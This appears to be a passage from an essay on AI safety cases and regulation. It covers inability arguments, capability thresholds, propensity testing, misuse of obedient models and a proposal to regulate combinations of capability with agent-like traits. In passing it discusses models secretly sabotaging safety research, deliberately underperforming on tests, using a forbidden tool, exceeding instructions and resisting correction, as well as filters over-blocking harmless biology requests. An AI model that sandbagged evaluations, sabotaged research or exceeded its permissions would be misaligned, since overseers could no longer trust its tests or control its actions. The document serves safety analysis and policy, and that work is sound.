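Suppose that, after testing, a developer puts the chance that its model could secretly sabotage the developer's safety research at 0.1 per cent (an invented figure). The risk of such sabotage is then at most 0.1 per cent, even if the model is certainly hostile and has every opportunity. The developer can reach this conclusion without knowing anything about the model's values.

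Suppose a more capable successor has a 20 per cent chance of being able to do it. To keep the risk at 0.1 per cent, the developer has to show that the chance of both a motive and an opportunity is no more than 0.5 per cent. That requires evidence from propensity tests, monitoring and restrictions on access, which is harder to interpret than a failed attempt at sabotage.

Anthropic's recommendations for the misalignment threshold include this change. A developer's argument for safety "may initially be relatively simple and rely heavily on capability limitations". As the risk becomes harder to rule out, the argument will probably need some combination of internal restrictions, monitoring, tests of whether the model could carry out irreversible sabotage, and evidence that the model has no propensity to deceive or manipulate.

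Anthropic has moved in this direction. In February 2026, under an earlier version of the policy, it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research. Crossing it would have required a full argument about misalignment. But Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that ruling out that the model had crossed it was "becoming increasingly difficult" and involved more subjective judgement than it would like, so it published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway.

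By August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supported its assessment of misalignment with eight main claims. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Others are that known misalignment would do little expected harm, that severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe in several other cases. Together they make a more complete argument than inability alone, but there are also more claims that could fail. The report lists as a limitation that capabilities and propensities might change suddenly with scale. If both rose at once, several of the claims could fail together.

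#### Mistaking a poor test for a lack of ability

The inability argument is only as strong as the tests behind it, and a model can fail a test it would have passed with better prompting or more attempts. In 2024, Anthropic disclosed that some of its evaluations had omitted basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or choosing the best of several attempts. It thought the risk that it had substantially underestimated the model's capabilities was low. But an attacker would use these techniques, so developers need to use them in their tests.

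Anthropic's first policy allowed for such errors with a safety margin, intended to ensure that tests gave a warning while a model was still a sixfold increase in scale short of the dangerous level. The company replaced this margin in 2024 because the science of testing couldn't support such a precise figure. Developers now have to argue that a model is far enough from a threshold without an agreed way to measure the distance.

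A model might also fail on purpose. The inability argument is meant to avoid assumptions about motive, but it assumes that the model did its best in the test. Developers can rely less on this assumption by training the model directly on the dangerous task and rewarding success, since hiding an ability is harder when training rewards its use. They can also test whether the model can deliberately underperform without being detected. As models get better at this, failing a test becomes weaker evidence that they lack the ability.

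Finally, a finding that a model can't cause harm applies only to the harm that the developer tested. A model that can't replace a leading weapons specialist may still be able to break into a hospital's network, and one that can't secretly sabotage research on its own may be able to help an employee do it.

### What capability thresholds leave out

The skills that make a model dangerous often make it useful too. A vaccine researcher and someone planning to spread a virus may ask many of the same questions. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic changed Fable 5 to block about 85 per cent fewer biology requests, because too many of the blocked requests were harmless. The model continued to block dual-use work in fields such as virology and toxicology.

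Such errors are hard to avoid because attackers are rare. Suppose, for illustration, that a model receives 10 million biology requests, 100 of them malicious. A filter that catches 99 per cent of malicious requests and wrongly blocks 1 per cent of the others would stop 99 malicious requests and about 100,000 legitimate ones. Reducing the wrongful blocks by 85 per cent would still leave about 15,000. Better filters and vetting researchers both help, but they cost money and don't remove the overlap between legitimate and malicious requests.

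A threshold can also trigger safeguards before an ability is dangerous enough to need them. Anthropic's first policy would have automatically imposed stricter safeguards on models that could copy themselves and operate autonomously. In 2024, the company decided that these abilities, at the levels it had originally considered, did not justify those safeguards. It turned the threshold into a checkpoint that would prompt further investigation instead.

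Most importantly, a safety rule based on capability alone leaves out how inclined a model is to use its dangerous capabilities. In PropensityBench, Gemini 2.0 Flash used the forbidden tool far more often than Claude Sonnet 4, even though the tool was equally easy for both to use. A rule that ignored this difference would allow both models the same access to a company's servers and give developers no regulatory reward for making a model more trustworthy.

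Summerfield and colleagues point out that nobody knows how capability and inclination are related, or how either changes as models grow. They recommend testing the two separately.

### Obedient models in bad hands

Summerfield and colleagues consider capability without propensity a risk "of a different order" because a compliant model does what people tell it to do. But it will also obey a thief or a malicious employee, so whether obedience makes a model safe depends on who gives the orders.

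Suppose one user in a million would try to cause a catastrophe (again, the numbers are invented). If 10 million people have access to a fully compliant model, it will help about 10 people who are trying to cause one. If only 100 people have access, the expected number of such users is 0.0001, and careful vetting could reduce it further. The model is equally capable and obedient in both cases. Wide release can therefore make obedience a hazard rather than a protection when a model has dangerous abilities.

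The argument from obedience is stronger for harm that a model starts by itself. If the model in this example were inclined to cause a catastrophe, all of its 10 million users could be running a potential attacker without knowing it, instead of only the 10 who wanted one. Developers can also correct a mistake by giving an obedient model a new instruction, while a model that pursued its own aims might resist. A hostile inclination therefore adds a danger that screening users would not remove.

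Summerfield and colleagues add that a model which schemes only because someone told it to is "considerably less worrisome" than one that forms malign goals without instruction. This is reasonable when the instruction comes from a researcher in a laboratory, but less reassuring when it comes from a government that wants to deceive its opponents, because the model may deceive just as skilfully under orders as on its own initiative.

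A fully compliant model is easier to misuse than one that refuses harmful requests, such as requests for help making a weapon. Developers want a model that lets them correct it or shut it down but refuses harmful requests from anyone, including them. Rules based only on a model's willingness to follow instructions would not distinguish accepting correction from complying with harmful requests.

### Regulating combinations of traits

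In *AI Systems of Concern*, Matteucci and colleagues propose that governments look for dangerous combinations of capability and "Property X", a cluster of traits that includes agent-like behaviour, long-range planning and strategic awareness (an understanding of power and how to influence events). They argue that a system high in both is intrinsically dangerous because its developers would struggle to guarantee control.

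Matteucci and colleagues compare this to electricity generation. A country's emissions depend on how much power it generates and how much carbon each unit releases, so it can cut emissions by using less power, switching to cleaner sources or capturing the carbon. The equivalents for AI are limiting capability, limiting Property X and solving alignment. They focus on limiting Property X because they think people can get most of AI's benefits without it. They expect the main losses to be in work that needs long-term planning and a lot of autonomy, such as military operations and independent scientific discovery.

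Their proposal works in two stages, because testing every system for Property X would be expensive and intrusive:

1. A regulator looks for signs of high capability, such as the computing power used in training, the size of the model and how little human supervision it has.
2. Experts assess the systems that this identifies for Property X. If one scores above a set level, its developer has to complete further tests and keep audit logs before continuing.

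The regulator would need to be independent and have the power to inspect facilities and interview staff. It could also check a random sample of systems, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does with nuclear material, since it would never have enough inspectors to examine everything.

Nobody has yet defined Property X precisely enough to measure it. Matteucci and colleagues expect experts to agree broadly on which systems have it, and offer their own ratings as an illustration. In 2023, they rated AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, as none to low and ChatGPT as low to medium. They gave a high rating to Gato, a system that could play games and control a robot arm but was not especially good at either. Property X and capability need separate scores because a weak system like Gato is not much of a threat, however agent-like it is.

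The ChatGPT rating was based partly on the system's having "no agency", but developers have since connected similar models to tools and trained them to work for hours. A regulator would therefore need to assess the whole system in use, including its software and permissions, and repeat the assessment when any of these changed. The 2023 proposal already includes scrutiny throughout a system's life.

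Property X also differs from a bad motive. Planning and strategic awareness are partly capabilities, and a system could have plenty of both while pursuing an aim that everyone shares. GPT-6.1 Astra and a better-behaved model might get the same planning score, even though only GPT-6.1 Astra tended to exceed its instructions. A useful assessment would need to measure this tendency separately.

The comparison with electricity does not hold for misuse. Generating more power from a perfectly clean source adds no carbon, but making an AI more capable can add danger even if it has no Property X. A model that designs toxic molecules does not plan, yet it may be all the help a skilled chemist needs. Matteucci and colleagues exclude such systems to keep their analysis narrow. A government that regulated only systems that combine high capability with high Property X would exclude them too, so it would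 need a second trigger for systems whose capabilities are dangerous when people misuse them.

The second trigger could lead to different requirements. The developer of a molecule-design model would have to secure it and vet its users, while the developer of an autonomous agent would also have to limit its permissions and show how it behaves when its task is impossible. If someone connected the molecule-design model to an agent that could order chemicals, both sets of requirements would apply. The regulator would first have to learn of the connection, which could be difficult if a customer made it after the developer had passed every test.
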